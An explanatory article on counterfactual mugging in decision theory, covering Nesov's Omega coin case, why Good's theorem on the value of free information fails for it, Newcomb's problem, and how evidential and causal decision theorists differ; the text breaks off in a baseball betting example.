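# Counterfactual mugging and the cost of learning how the coin landed

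## What happens in counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. A stranger asks the agent for money and offers nothing in return. The stranger truthfully says that if a coin had landed the other way, the stranger would have paid the agent a much larger sum, provided that the agent is one that hands over the money when the coin lands as it did. The larger payment is the "counterfactual" of the name, because it would have happened only if the coin had landed differently. People who have thought hard about the case disagree on whether the agent should pay, and the disagreement bears on the common-sense idea that a rational agent is never worse off for learning something relevant at no cost.

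Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, set out the case on the discussion site Less Wrong. Omega, a being that can predict what people will choose, comes to the agent and says that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and so Omega asks for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what the agent would do on tails even when the coin lands heads and it never gets to ask. On tails it asks payers and refusers alike, so the request gives away nothing about the prediction. (Some commenters under the post missed this and decided that the story contradicted itself.)

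To compare paying with refusing, decision theorists use expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average over its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For sums of this size a dollar can stand for a unit of utility. Before the toss, the comparison looks like this:

| What the agent does when asked | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected value before the toss |
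|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nesov calculated the $4,950 as 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100. Even if the coin had only a 1 per cent chance of landing heads, a payer would still expect to gain $1. Omega need not be infallible either. With a fair coin, if Omega predicts payers and refusers equally well, payers do better on average once it is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

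But the agent decides after the toss. The coin has landed tails, so the agent can no longer get the $10,000, and paying would only make the agent $100 poorer.

### Updating and policies

Decision theorists call a judgement *ex ante* if it is made from the standpoint of an agent who does not yet know the result, and *ex post* if it is made from the standpoint of one who does. In most of life the two are consistent. Suppose someone holds a ticket that pays $60 if a fair die, already rolled and hidden under a cup, shows a six. The ticket is worth $10 in expectation. A friend peeks and truthfully reports that the number is even. Three numbers remain, so the probability of a six rises from one sixth to one third, and the ticket is now worth $20. If the friend had reported an odd number, the ticket would have been worth nothing. This reasoning is called *updating*, which means replacing the old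 probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has learned, then choosing by the new ones.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Suppose a buyer who cannot hear the friend offers $15 for the ticket. With two possible reports and two acts after each, the holder has four policies. Always keeping the ticket is worth $10 ex ante, and always selling it is worth $15. Keeping it on "even" and selling it on "odd" is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $15 = $17.50, while the reverse is worth $7.50. The best policy ex ante is therefore to keep on "even" and sell on "odd", and a holder who makes no plan, but waits for the report and updates, will do the same. Cases like this make free information seem harmless, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that under certain assumptions it never lowers expected utility.

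In Nesov's case the agent has a choice only if it sees tails, so it has two policies, paying and refusing. Before the coin is tossed, paying is better by $4,950 in expectation. Once the agent has seen tails, refusing is better by $100, so an agent that waits and updates will refuse, which is not the policy that was best in advance.

### What the stipulations rule out

Nesov's wording rules out most of the reasons for paying or refusing that have nothing to do with this conflict. The agent knows that Omega is entirely honest and does not twist words. Otherwise the agent would have good reason to refuse, since a stranger who describes a coin toss nobody else saw is most likely a swindler.

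Nesov also stipulates that the agent's choice will affect nothing else and that the agent will never see Omega again. If Omega came back every week, an agent could pay $100 today as an ordinary investment, to keep up a habit or a record that brings in $10,000 on a later toss. One commenter under Nesov's post offered a parallel in which similar motives easily arise. A lottery sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left. You are out, so your neighbour and best friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. One reader answered that of course you owe him. Others replied that you have a long friendship with Bob, that the $100 is partly an investment in it, and that you want Bob to do the same for you next time. These reasons don't apply to Omega, because the agent has no friendship with it and will never meet it again. The lottery story also differs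 in that nothing makes Bob's handing over a winning ticket depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing one.

An agent that heard of the deal in advance could prepare by signing a contract with a third party, under which it forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega the $100. On tails it would then choose to pay, because refusing would cost more. What decision theorists call binding would be stronger still, because, as Wolfgang Schwarz explains it, binding leaves the later self no decision to make. Nesov rules out all such preparation by having the agent learn of the deal and the result at the same moment, so whether it pays depends only on how it reasons at that moment.

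Nesov's last and oddest stipulation is that the coin is deterministic. He has in mind the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If Omega had tossed a quantum coin, and if that interpretation is right, then a copy of the agent in another branch has $10,000, and paying looks like one copy giving up money to benefit another. An agent that cares about its copies might accept that without any puzzle. With a deterministic coin, practically every branch gets tails, and Nesov tells the reader to disregard the tiny fraction that does not, so no copy of the agent gets the prize.

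A deterministic coin can still be fair, according to a comment under the post, because it only has to be fifty-fifty for the agent. Omega may have known the result all along, but the ex ante sum uses the agent's probabilities, and those were even. Another commenter added a necessary condition, that Omega's decision to offer the deal must not depend on what it knows about the coin. If Omega played only when it foresaw tails, it would never pay anybody, and an agent that knew this would have no reason to pay, either ex ante or ex post.

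### Earlier and later versions

Josh von Korff, then a graduate student in physics at Berkeley, invented a similar case before Nesov did. A comment under Nesov's post points to a 2007 report of it by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, but wrongly describes von Korff as "reinventing" counterfactual mugging. In von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. He can choose whether to give the beggar a penny. The god gives him a gold coin if, and only if, he would have given a beggar a penny had he met one instead. Von Korff proposed that people should plan all their future decisions to maximise their expected utility as it stands now, and then stick to the plan. A traveller who does this gives the penny, even if he cares only about himself. Von Korff also observed that if this were the only way to get food, people would see the generous prosper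 and generosity would spread. That is true, but Nesov's version is better for the purpose here because it deliberately excludes repetition, which daily encounters bring back.

Later versions of the problem change the details. *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018), a blog post, quotes a version by the blogger Scott Alexander in which God asks for $5 on heads and would have paid $1,000,000 on tails. In this report Omega always asks on tails, but other texts may swap the two sides.

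*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a version that doesn't need a superhuman being. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at working out how Alice thinks, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, *p* falls to zero and she loses nothing. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever it is. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. So before the draw Alice wants to be committed to hiding the card, but if she then sees a low card, which corresponds to the coin landing tails, she would save 25 cents by showing it.

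### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Omega had already appeared in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay that Nesov lists as related. The essay retells a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Omega sets down two boxes, A and B, and leaves. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Omega has been right on all 100 occasions so far.

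The two leading theories of rational choice give different answers here. Both maximise expected utility but compute it differently, and Sjölander (2026) states the difference compactly in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) picks the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *A* = *a*), its expected utility conditional on its doing *a*. Informally, it picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on taking box B alone and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on taking both, so it takes one box. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) picks the act with the highest E(*U*(*a*)), where *U*(*a*) is the utility that would result if something outside the situation set the act to *a* and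 left unchanged everything that the act does not cause. The contents of box B are already fixed, and the act does not cause them. Whatever probability *q* the agent gives to the million being there, one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth that plus $1,000, so it takes both.

Decades of argument have not produced a consensus on Newcomb's problem, as Sjölander notes, but CDT and EDT agree about counterfactual mugging. Under both theories, an updating agent keeps its money. In Newcomb's problem the agent does not know what is in box B, so its choice can still be evidence about the contents. Once the agent in Nesov's story has updated on tails, it knows that it will not get the $10,000. Paying causes a loss of $100 and is evidence of nothing except that loss.

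### The conflict

Later in 2009, Nesov changed the coin as well. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of tossing a coin, and asks for $100 because the digit is even. This is a *logical coin*, settled by a mathematical fact that the agent could in principle compute, whereas the result of an *empirical coin* is a fact about the world that the agent has to observe. Nesov's original coin is deterministic but still empirical, because the agent couldn't work out how it fell by calculation alone. The discussion that follows is about the empirical coin.

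Suppose someone does hear about the deal on Monday, the day before the toss. On Monday they hope to turn out to be a payer, and they would gladly sign the contract with the $1,000 penalty, but nobody offers it. On Tuesday the coin lands tails and Omega asks for the $100. The person has learned one true fact, free of charge, and now thinks it better to keep the money. They still want what they wanted on Monday, which is to have more money rather than less, unlike a dieter whose desires shift between making a resolution in the morning and seeing cake. Nor have they found a mistake in Monday's arithmetic, which was correct.

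In Nesov's version, the agent learns of the deal only after the toss, so it never lives through that Monday and can only reconstruct what it would have thought. Even so, the same agent, with the same goals, approves of paying when it judges from before the toss and disapproves when it judges from after.

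## Why does free information normally never hurt, and what goes wrong here?

An agent that expects to refuse on tails would rather commit to a choice before the toss than wait to see how the coin lands, even though seeing the coin is free and relevant. The usual advice is to take such information. Good's theorem justifies this advice, but one step in its short proof is false for Omega's coin.

### Good's theorem

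Good's theorem concerns an agent that can either choose from a set of acts now, or make an observation first and then choose from the same set. If the observation is free, looking first has at least as high an ex ante expected utility as choosing now, and a higher one unless a single act would be best whatever the agent observed. "Free" has to cover every kind of cost. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, count time and lost opportunities as well as money, so the theorem doesn't imply that you should have every accountant in town check your tax return.

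Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should make new observations if a probability is always relative to the evidence one already has. Others had found the answer earlier. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem on two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected forerunner from 1931. Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, thought the result almost obvious because, as quoted by Wheeler in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, "the person is free to ignore the observation." An agent that looks can still do whatever it would have done without looking, so it seems that looking can't leave it worse off.

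The proof makes this precise. Write *u*(*x*, *s*) for the utility of doing act *x* when the world is in state *s*, and P(*s*) for the agent's probability for that state. An agent that chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility, so choosing now is worth

maxₓ Σₛ P(*s*) *u*(*x*, *s*)

Here Σₛ stands for the sum over all states, and maxₓ for the highest value that any available act achieves. If the agent first observes *e*, it updates to P(*s* | *e*) and takes the act that is then best. It does not know beforehand what it will observe, so it has to average over the possible observations. Looking first is therefore worth

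Σₑ P(*e*) maxₓ Σₛ P(*s* | *e*) *u*(*x*, *s*)

We can compare the two expressions by splitting each one up by observation. Let *g*(*x*, *e*) be Σₛ P(*s* and *e*) *u*(*x*, *s*), the part of act *x*'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the agent would observe *e*. Looking first is worth Σₑ maxₓ *g*(*x*, *e*), because P(*e*) × P(*s* | *e*) equals P(*s* and *e*). Choosing now is worth maxₓ Σₑ *g*(*x*, *e*), because every case falls under exactly one observation, so the parts of an act's expected utility add up to the whole.

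Only the order of the two operations differs. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all the observations together; call the best such act *x*\*. An agent that looks first picks an act for each observation separately. For any given observation, the act it picks contributes at least as much as *x*\* would, because *x*\* was one of the candidates. If that is true of every observation, it is true of the sum:

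Σₑ maxₓ *g*(*x*, *e*) ≥ maxₓ Σₑ *g*(*x*, *e*)

A sum of maxima is at least as great as the maximum of the sums, which is what Good needed to show.

Ahmed and Salow offer an analogy. A government wants to maximize the total income of the United States and has several tax regimes to choose from. It can impose one regime on the whole country, or it can give each state the regime that is best for that state. Going state by state can't produce a lower total, because each state earns at least as much as it would under any uniform regime.

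### A racing tip

Their worked example is a bet on a horse called Red Rum, which wins $1 if he wins the race and loses $1 if he doesn't. Before deciding, the agent can listen for free to a tipster, who will forecast either a win or a loss. Ahmed and Salow leave the probabilities open. Suppose that the agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely, and gives Red Rum a 70 per cent chance if the tipster forecasts a win and a 20 per cent chance if he forecasts a loss. The bet is then worth $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40 after a favourable forecast and $0.20 − $0.80 = −$0.60 after an unfavourable one. Each forecast has probability one half, so the contributions *g*(*x*, *e*) are half of these amounts:

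| | Tipster forecasts a win | Tipster forecasts a loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | +$0.20 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Best act in each column | +$0.20 | $0 | +$0.20 |

An agent that has to choose now expects to lose $0.10 by betting, so it stays out and gets $0. An agent that hears the forecast first bets only if it is favourable, and expects to gain $0.20.

The theorem holds even if the tipster is bad at forecasting. If Red Rum's chances were the same after either forecast, not betting would be best in both columns, and listening would be worth as much as not listening. If the tipster were so reliably wrong that Red Rum did better after an unfavourable forecast, the agent would bet against his advice and still profit. The gain from listening is in expectation, judged before the tipster speaks, so the agent may still end up worse off. With these numbers, there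 is a 15 per cent chance that it hears a favourable forecast, bets, and loses its dollar.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, both now and after looking, and that it is certain beforehand that it will update correctly and then maximise. Skyrms imagines a prisoner of the film villain Khan, who is about to put a worm into the prisoner's brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. That prisoner would be better off observing nothing. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, thinks the problem is much more widespread, because no rational person should be completely certain of updating correctly when they might, for example, have a stroke. If Neth is right, even an ideal agent sometimes has reason to turn down free information because it doubts its own future reasoning, but the agent that Omega visits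 has no such doubts.

The agent must also make exactly one of the possible observations in every case. The racing tip meets this condition because the tipster forecasts either a win or a loss, never both. If the observations overlapped, adding up the parts of an act's expected utility would count some cases twice, and the sum would not equal the whole.

Looking must also not disturb whatever the payoffs depend on. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it is time to light it, Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, and Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, gives a milder example. Someone about to bet that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol in it can start the engine to read the gauge, but the engine burns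 petrol. Sometimes the knowledge itself lowers a payoff. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography until a plot summary reveals the villain.

The proof also assumes that the payoff, *u*(*x*, *s*), depends only on the act and the state. This assumption is so natural that it is easy to miss in the notation. Skyrms lists it among the features of Savage's theory. Betting on Red Rum satisfies it, since an agent who bets after the tipster forecasts a win gets a dollar if the horse wins, whatever the agent would have done after the other forecast.

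### Where the proof fails for Omega's coin

In Nesov's story, the agent maximises expected utility and knows that it will update. The coin lands either heads or tails, and looking at it doesn't change the result. But on heads, where the agent has nothing to decide, Omega gives it $10,000 if it would have paid on tails and nothing if it would have refused. Since no function of the state and the act done in that state can give both results, the payoff has to be a function *U* of the state and the policy, with *U*(heads, pay on tails) = $10,000 and *U*(heads, refuse on tails) = $0.

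Halving the payoffs, because each side of the coin has probability one half, gives a table like the one for Red Rum:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$5,000 | −$50 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Best entry in each column | +$5,000 | $0 | +$5,000 |

In the racing example, an agent could get the payoffs in the bottom row by betting after one forecast and staying out after the other. No agent can get the bottom-row payoffs here, because it would have to refuse to pay on tails and still be rewarded on heads. Omega correctly predicts who would pay on tails and rewards only those agents.

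So the inequality at the end of the proof still holds, since $5,000 is more than $4,950. The proof fails earlier, where it equates the value of looking first with the sum of the best entries. An agent that looks first does take the best entry in the tails column, but that makes it a refuser, which puts it in the second row for heads as well, and its total is $0.

The tax analogy fails in the same way if incomes in one state depend on taxes in another. Suppose a small tax in Wyoming pays for research that makes Alabama rich. A government that gives each state the tax policy that is best for that state alone will abolish the tax, and the country as a whole will be poorer.

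Savage's remark remains true of the agent that Omega visits. The agent is free to ignore the toss and pay, and a policy of doing so has an expected value of $4,950. But an updating agent does not want to ignore the toss once it has seen tails. With an ordinary bet, changing one's act after an observation can only help, because the change affects only the cases in which one makes that observation. Here, refusing to pay after tails also affects what the agent receives on heads, so in expectation it saves $50 on tails and costs $5,000 on heads.

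Pruss states a condition that identifies the same fault. Given any particular result, each wager must be worth the same whether or not the agent learns that result. Omega's coin violates this condition, although seeing heads does not itself make the prize less valuable. On heads, an agent that has settled on paying without looking gets $10,000. One that looks before deciding gets nothing, because looking would have led it to refuse to pay on tails.

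Schwarz also objects to how the proof calculates the value of looking, which he calls "a hand-wavy shortcut". He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is offered a look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken into account how the agent will respond to the offer. Suppose the agent follows EDT and is convinced that it will decline to look and will take only the opaque box. It is then almost sure that the box holds $1,000,000. Anyone who looks will take both boxes whatever they see, so Good's expression gives looking a value of nearly $1,001,000. That is absurd by the agent's own standards, since looking and then taking both boxes would be strong evidence that the opaque box is empty.

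In another of Schwarz's cases, Good's proof gives the wrong value for *not* looking. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence in favour of either, and has put $1 in that one. The agent may read a note that names the right box with 90 per cent reliability. It gets the dollar if it doesn't read the note, but if it does, it follows the note and expects only 90 cents. However, a causal decision theorist who has no idea beforehand which box they will take gives each box an even chance of holding the dollar, so Good's expression for the value of choosing now comes to only 50 cents. The case is closely related to counterfactual mugging, because what the agent finds in the box after reading the note depends on what it would have done if it hadn't read it.

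Could one rescue the proof by making Omega's prediction part of the state? There would then be four states, heads or tails combined with a prediction that the agent pays or refuses. The payoff would again depend only on the state and the act, because an agent gets $10,000 whenever the coin lands heads and Omega has predicted that it pays. But the probabilities of the states would now depend on how the agent chooses. For an agent that would pay, the state with the prize has probability one half, and for an agent that would refuse, it has probability zero. The proof uses a single set of probabilities P(*s*) for every act, an assumption that decision theorists call act-state independence, so redescribing the states only moves the failure from the payoffs to the probabilities. (CDT and EDT handle this kind of dependence differently.)

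Nobody finds it surprising that information can hurt in games, where other players respond to what one is likely to do. Wheeler retells an example from the game theorist Martin Osborne. Two players choose at the same time, and neither knows which of two equally likely states they are in. One has a safe option and two risky ones, and each risky option is the best in one state and the worst in the other. While she doesn't know the state, she plays safe. Her opponent expects this and cooperates, and each gets 2. If she learns the state and he knows she has learned it, she could get 3 by taking the right risky option, provided he still cooperated. But he would then get nothing, so he protects himself instead, and she ends up with at most 1.5.

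She would do better if she could learn the state and still play safe, but he knows she wouldn't play safe once she had learned it. Omega responds to the agent's whole policy in much the same way. According to Wheeler, the received view is that information can hurt in games but never hurts someone who decides alone. Wheeler rejects this view because of cases where people's probabilities are imprecise. Counterfactual mugging is a problem for it even when every probability is exact. Omega has no interests of its own in the story and could be a machine, so the agent seems to be deciding alone.

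### How well Omega has to predict

The accuracy of 50.5 per cent that Omega needs with Nesov's numbers follows from a general condition. Let *q* be the chance of heads, *R* the prize, *c* the price that Omega asks for on tails, and *a* the probability that Omega predicts correctly, which for now is the same for payers and refusers. On heads a payer gets the prize if Omega is right about it, and a refuser gets the prize if Omega is wrong about it. Their expected values before the toss are:

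- Paying: *qaR* − (1 − *q*)*c*
- Refusing: *q*(1 − *a*)*R*

Subtracting the value of refusing from the value of paying shows that paying is better ex ante when

*q*(2*a* − 1)*R* > (1 − *q*)*c*

The left side is what the agent gains on heads by being a payer, and the right side is what it gives up on tails. With Nesov's numbers the condition becomes (2*a* − 1) × $10,000 > $100, so *a* must be above 50.5 per cent.

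| Omega's accuracy | Expected value of paying | Expected value of refusing | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |
| 90% | $4,450 | $500 | $3,950 |
| 60% | $2,950 | $2,000 | $950 |
| 50.5% | $2,475 | $2,475 | $0 |
| 50% | $2,450 | $2,500 | −$50 |

At 50 per cent accuracy, Omega's prediction is unrelated to what the agent would do. The agent has an even chance of the prize on heads whatever its policy, so its expected payoff on heads no longer depends on what it would do on tails, and Good's theorem applies again. Refusing is best both before and after the toss. Between 50 and 50.5 per cent, the payoff on heads does depend on the agent's policy on tails, so the theorem's proof fails. But the dependence is too weak to outweigh the $100, and an agent that looks and refuses still loses nothing.

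Omega has to be right more than 50.5 per cent of the time, which a friend who knows the agent well could probably manage. The threshold is this low only because the prize is a hundred times the payment. If Omega asked for $5,000 on tails, it would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. If it asked for the full $10,000, an agent judging from before the toss would have no reason to pay, even if Omega were perfect.

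The assumption that Omega predicts payers and refusers equally well is important. Suppose that nine people in ten would pay, and that Omega predicts that everybody will. It is then right 90 per cent of the time, but refusers get the prize on heads just as payers do, so nobody gains anything by paying. In general, 2*a* − 1 in the condition should be replaced by the probability that Omega predicts payment from someone who would pay, minus the probability that it predicts payment from someone who wouldn't. With Nesov's numbers, this difference has to exceed one percentage point.

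### Making an act depend on the answer to a question

Ahmed and Salow think that a weaker principle close to Good's theorem is a platitude, though they don't regard the theorem itself as one. This principle, which they call Conditionality, is that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. For example, if you are going to bet on a coin that may be biased, you have two options, heads or tails. If you can also make your bet depend on whether it will rain tomorrow, you have four: heads either way, tails either way, heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or tails if it rains and heads if it doesn't. These four include the original two, since betting on heads either way is just betting on heads. Adding options can't make the best available option worse. The proof needs only this fact and the assumption that the agent's preferences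 are orderly enough for numbers to represent them.

Conditionality does not require the agent to learn anything. In one of Ahmed and Salow's illustrations, you program a computer to detect what the coin is made of and place your bet accordingly. You may never find out the material yourself.

Good's theorem follows from Conditionality and two further premises. The first, which Ahmed and Salow call Questions, is that any observation gives the complete answer to some question that one could have specified beforehand. The second, Equivalence, is that for a rational agent, learning the answer and then choosing has the same result as choosing the best way for its act to depend on the answer. If both are true, looking first amounts to having a larger set of options, which includes ways of making the act depend on the answer.

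Ahmed and Salow do not discuss counterfactual mugging, but their premises can be applied to it. Questions holds, because seeing the coin completely answers the question of how it landed. To test Conditionality, imagine that before the toss, and before Omega has predicted anything, the agent can hand its wallet to a machine that detects how the coin lands and then pays or refuses as programmed. Omega predicts what the machine will do. Because Omega asks for money only on tails, only two programs are worth considering, and the better one, which pays on tails, is worth $4,950. Being able to make the payment depend on the coin has not hurt the agent, so Conditionality holds too. Equivalence fails, because the best way for the act to depend on the coin is to pay on tails, whereas an updating agent that learns of tails and then chooses will refuse, which is worth $0 judged before the toss.

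Ahmed and Salow's formal version of Conditionality builds each dependent act by combining prizes, so that "this act on heads, that act on tails" yields the first act's heads prize and the second act's tails prize. Here, combining the heads prize of paying with the tails prize of refusing would put the impossible $5,000 from the bottom row of the table on the menu. The menu therefore has to list whole policies, each with the payoff Omega would give it. The argument from the longer menu still works, because it never depended on how the prizes arise.

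The counterexamples in Ahmed and Salow's paper have other causes. Someone who glances at a clock face without markings can't read the hand exactly, and what they would learn from neighbouring positions overlaps, so Questions fails. Equivalence fails for people with Allais preferences, because how much they value a prize in one branch depends on what they would have got in the others. They may choose a sure million over a gamble with a better average, yet prefer the riskier gamble when neither option is safe. The agent that Omega visits reads the coin exactly and values each dollar the same in every branch, but its payoff depends on what it would do in the other branch.

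Equivalence also conflates learning the answer with choosing again in light of it, though an agent can do the first without the second. Learning how the coin landed does no harm by itself. An agent could see it land tails and still pay. Omega would have foreseen this, so the agent would have received the $10,000 on heads, and before the toss it would have had no reason to avoid learning the result.

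## Which agents lose by looking at the coin?

An updating agent that has seen tails keeps its $100 whether it follows CDT or EDT. Before it knows how the coin landed, its choice can depend on which theory it follows, so looking at the coin can cost one kind of agent thousands of dollars and the other kind nothing. Below, an *evidentialist* is an agent that follows EDT and a *causalist* is one that follows CDT, and both update on whatever they learn.

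### Informed, ignorant and bound

Suppose that Omega is always right, and that it predicts what the agent will actually do on tails, given what the agent will know by then. Omega finishes predicting before the agent chooses, unless the agent binds itself.

If the agent learns the result and then chooses, evidentialists and causalists both refuse on tails, and so both expect $0 before the toss.

Suppose the agent must choose without knowing how the coin landed. It gives a clerk a sealed slip that reads either "hand over $100 if tails" or "hand over nothing", and the clerk follows it. An evidentialist treats writing the first slip as conclusive evidence that Omega predicted payment. Its expected payoff is $4,950 given that it writes the first slip and $0 given that it writes the second, so it writes the first.

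A causalist reasons that Omega has already made its prediction and that nothing on the slip can change it. Let *k* be the probability it gives to Omega's having predicted payment. Then its two options are worth:

- Paying if tails: 0.5 × *k* × $10,000 − $50
- Paying nothing: 0.5 × *k* × $10,000

Paying nothing leaves the causalist $50 better off whatever *k* is, so the causalist refuses without having learned anything about the coin. Omega foresaw that too, and the causalist gets $0.

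In the last case, the agent can bind itself to pay before Omega makes its prediction. Doing so causes Omega to predict payment, so both kinds of agent bind themselves and expect $4,950.

| Situation | Evidentialist | Causalist |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the result, then chooses | Refuses: $0 | Refuses: $0 |
| Chooses without knowing the result | Pays: $4,950 | Refuses: $0 |
| Binds itself before Omega predicts | Pays: $4,950 | Pays: $4,950 |

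If Omega waited for the slip and based its prediction on it, the causalist would pay in the middle row too, because its choice would then cause the prize. An evidentialist doesn't care whether the prediction comes before or after its choice. According to *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, it pays as long as it can commit itself before it learns how the coin landed. The Less Wrong wiki's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* reports general agreement that an agent able to commit itself in advance should do so. A causalist can agree only if "in advance" means before the prediction, not just before the toss.

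### The price of staying ignorant

Suppose someone offers, for a fee, to keep the result from the agent until the clerk has carried out its instruction. An evidentialist expects $4,950 if it stays ignorant and nothing if it looks, so it would pay any fee below $4,950. At a fee of $4,900, it gains $5,100 on heads and loses $5,000 on tails, an average gain of $50. The trade is strange on tails, where the agent has spent $4,900 to avoid news that would have saved it $100.

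The most the agent will pay to avoid learning how the coin landed is the difference in expected value between paying Omega and refusing, calculated before seeing the coin. This difference shrinks as Omega gets less accurate, from $3,950 if Omega is right 90 per cent of the time to zero at 50.5 per cent.

A causalist doesn't lose by looking at the coin. It refuses to pay whether or not it knows the result, so its chance of the prize is the same either way. It would therefore pay nothing to avoid learning the result, but it would pay up to $4,950 for the ability to commit itself to paying before Omega makes its prediction.

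Causal decision theory (CDT) can advise against looking at free information. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, notes that it never does so unless the act of looking is itself evidence about facts that looking does nothing to cause. He adapts an example from Maher. Two closed boxes, one black and one white, each contain a quarter. You may bet that the black box's quarter lies heads up, and you win 50 cents if it does and lose $1 if it doesn't. Before betting, you may look inside the white box. Professor Finkelstein has predicted whether you will look, and if he expected you to, he left the black box's quarter heads up.

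Dziurosz-Serafinowicz makes Finkelstein 60 per cent reliable, but the trouble is easier to see at 90 per cent. Suppose a causalist starts out thinking that the quarter in the black box is equally likely to be heads or tails. If it looks in the white box, it will become 90 per cent confident of heads, merely because it looked, and will then take the bet. But when it decides whether to look, it still gives heads a probability of one half, and looking can't change how the quarter lies. At those odds, the bet is worth 0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25. It won't bet if it doesn't look, so it turns down the free look to stop itself from betting. With Omega's coin, a causalist refuses to pay whether or not it looks, so it has no such reason to avoid looking.

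### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist takes only the opaque box, B, and a causalist also takes box A with its $1,000. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) discusses a version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what is in B before choosing. The predictor fills B under the same rule as before.

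If B holds the million, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking B alone brings $1,000,000. If B is empty, taking both brings $1,000 and taking B alone brings nothing. Either way, both theories recommend taking both. The predictor foresees this and leaves B empty, so evidentialists and causalists alike can expect to leave with $1,000. An agent that takes only B whatever it sees can expect $1,000,000. (The story has to exclude agents who would take only B if it was empty and both boxes if it was full, since no prediction about them could come true.)

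The evidentialist would have received the million if box B had been opaque, so seeing into the box costs it $999,000. The causalist gets $1,000 in either version. Skyrms observes that an evidentialist will turn down a free peek into the opaque box if the predictor is equally accurate about people who receive that offer. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case called Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1, and an evidentialist pays.

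Binding also affects the two theories differently here. An evidentialist that can bind itself before it sees the boxes will commit to taking only B, and the predictor will have foreseen this and filled B. Meacham points out that binding doesn't help a causalist if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born. By the time a causalist can bind itself, it can no longer affect what is in B.

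Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, identifies what goes wrong for EDT in cases like this. He proposes that how much a rational person wants to do something now should equal how much she expects to want it after receiving new information. He compares your better-informed future self to a friend who shares your goals and initial beliefs but has since learned more. You should take such a friend's advice even if he can't tell you what he has learned.

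EDT violates this principle in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an evidentialist that hasn't seen inside box B values taking it alone at $979,000 more than taking both boxes. It also knows that it will prefer both boxes by $1,000 once it looks inside, whatever it finds. Its preference can shift predictably because what it sees in the box is correlated with what it will do. A causalist prefers both boxes by $1,000 both before and after looking.

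Omega's coin harms an evidentialist in a slightly different way. How the coin lands has nothing to do with whether the agent is a payer. The policy of paying on tails is worth $10,000 if the coin lands heads and −$100 if it lands tails. The average is $4,950, which is what the policy was worth before the toss, so an evidentialist satisfies Arntzenius's principle in this case. The agent still loses, because the principle averages over both results but the agent chooses only after tails. The friend's advice would be misleading in the same way, since he would say "refuse" after tails and have no advice to give after heads.

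### Ten baseball bets

Being told something true can also lead an evidentialist into a series of bad bets. In an example from Arntzenius, Mary is going to bet on a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is sure that the Yankees win 90 per cent of the time. Before each game she has to pick one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
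| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

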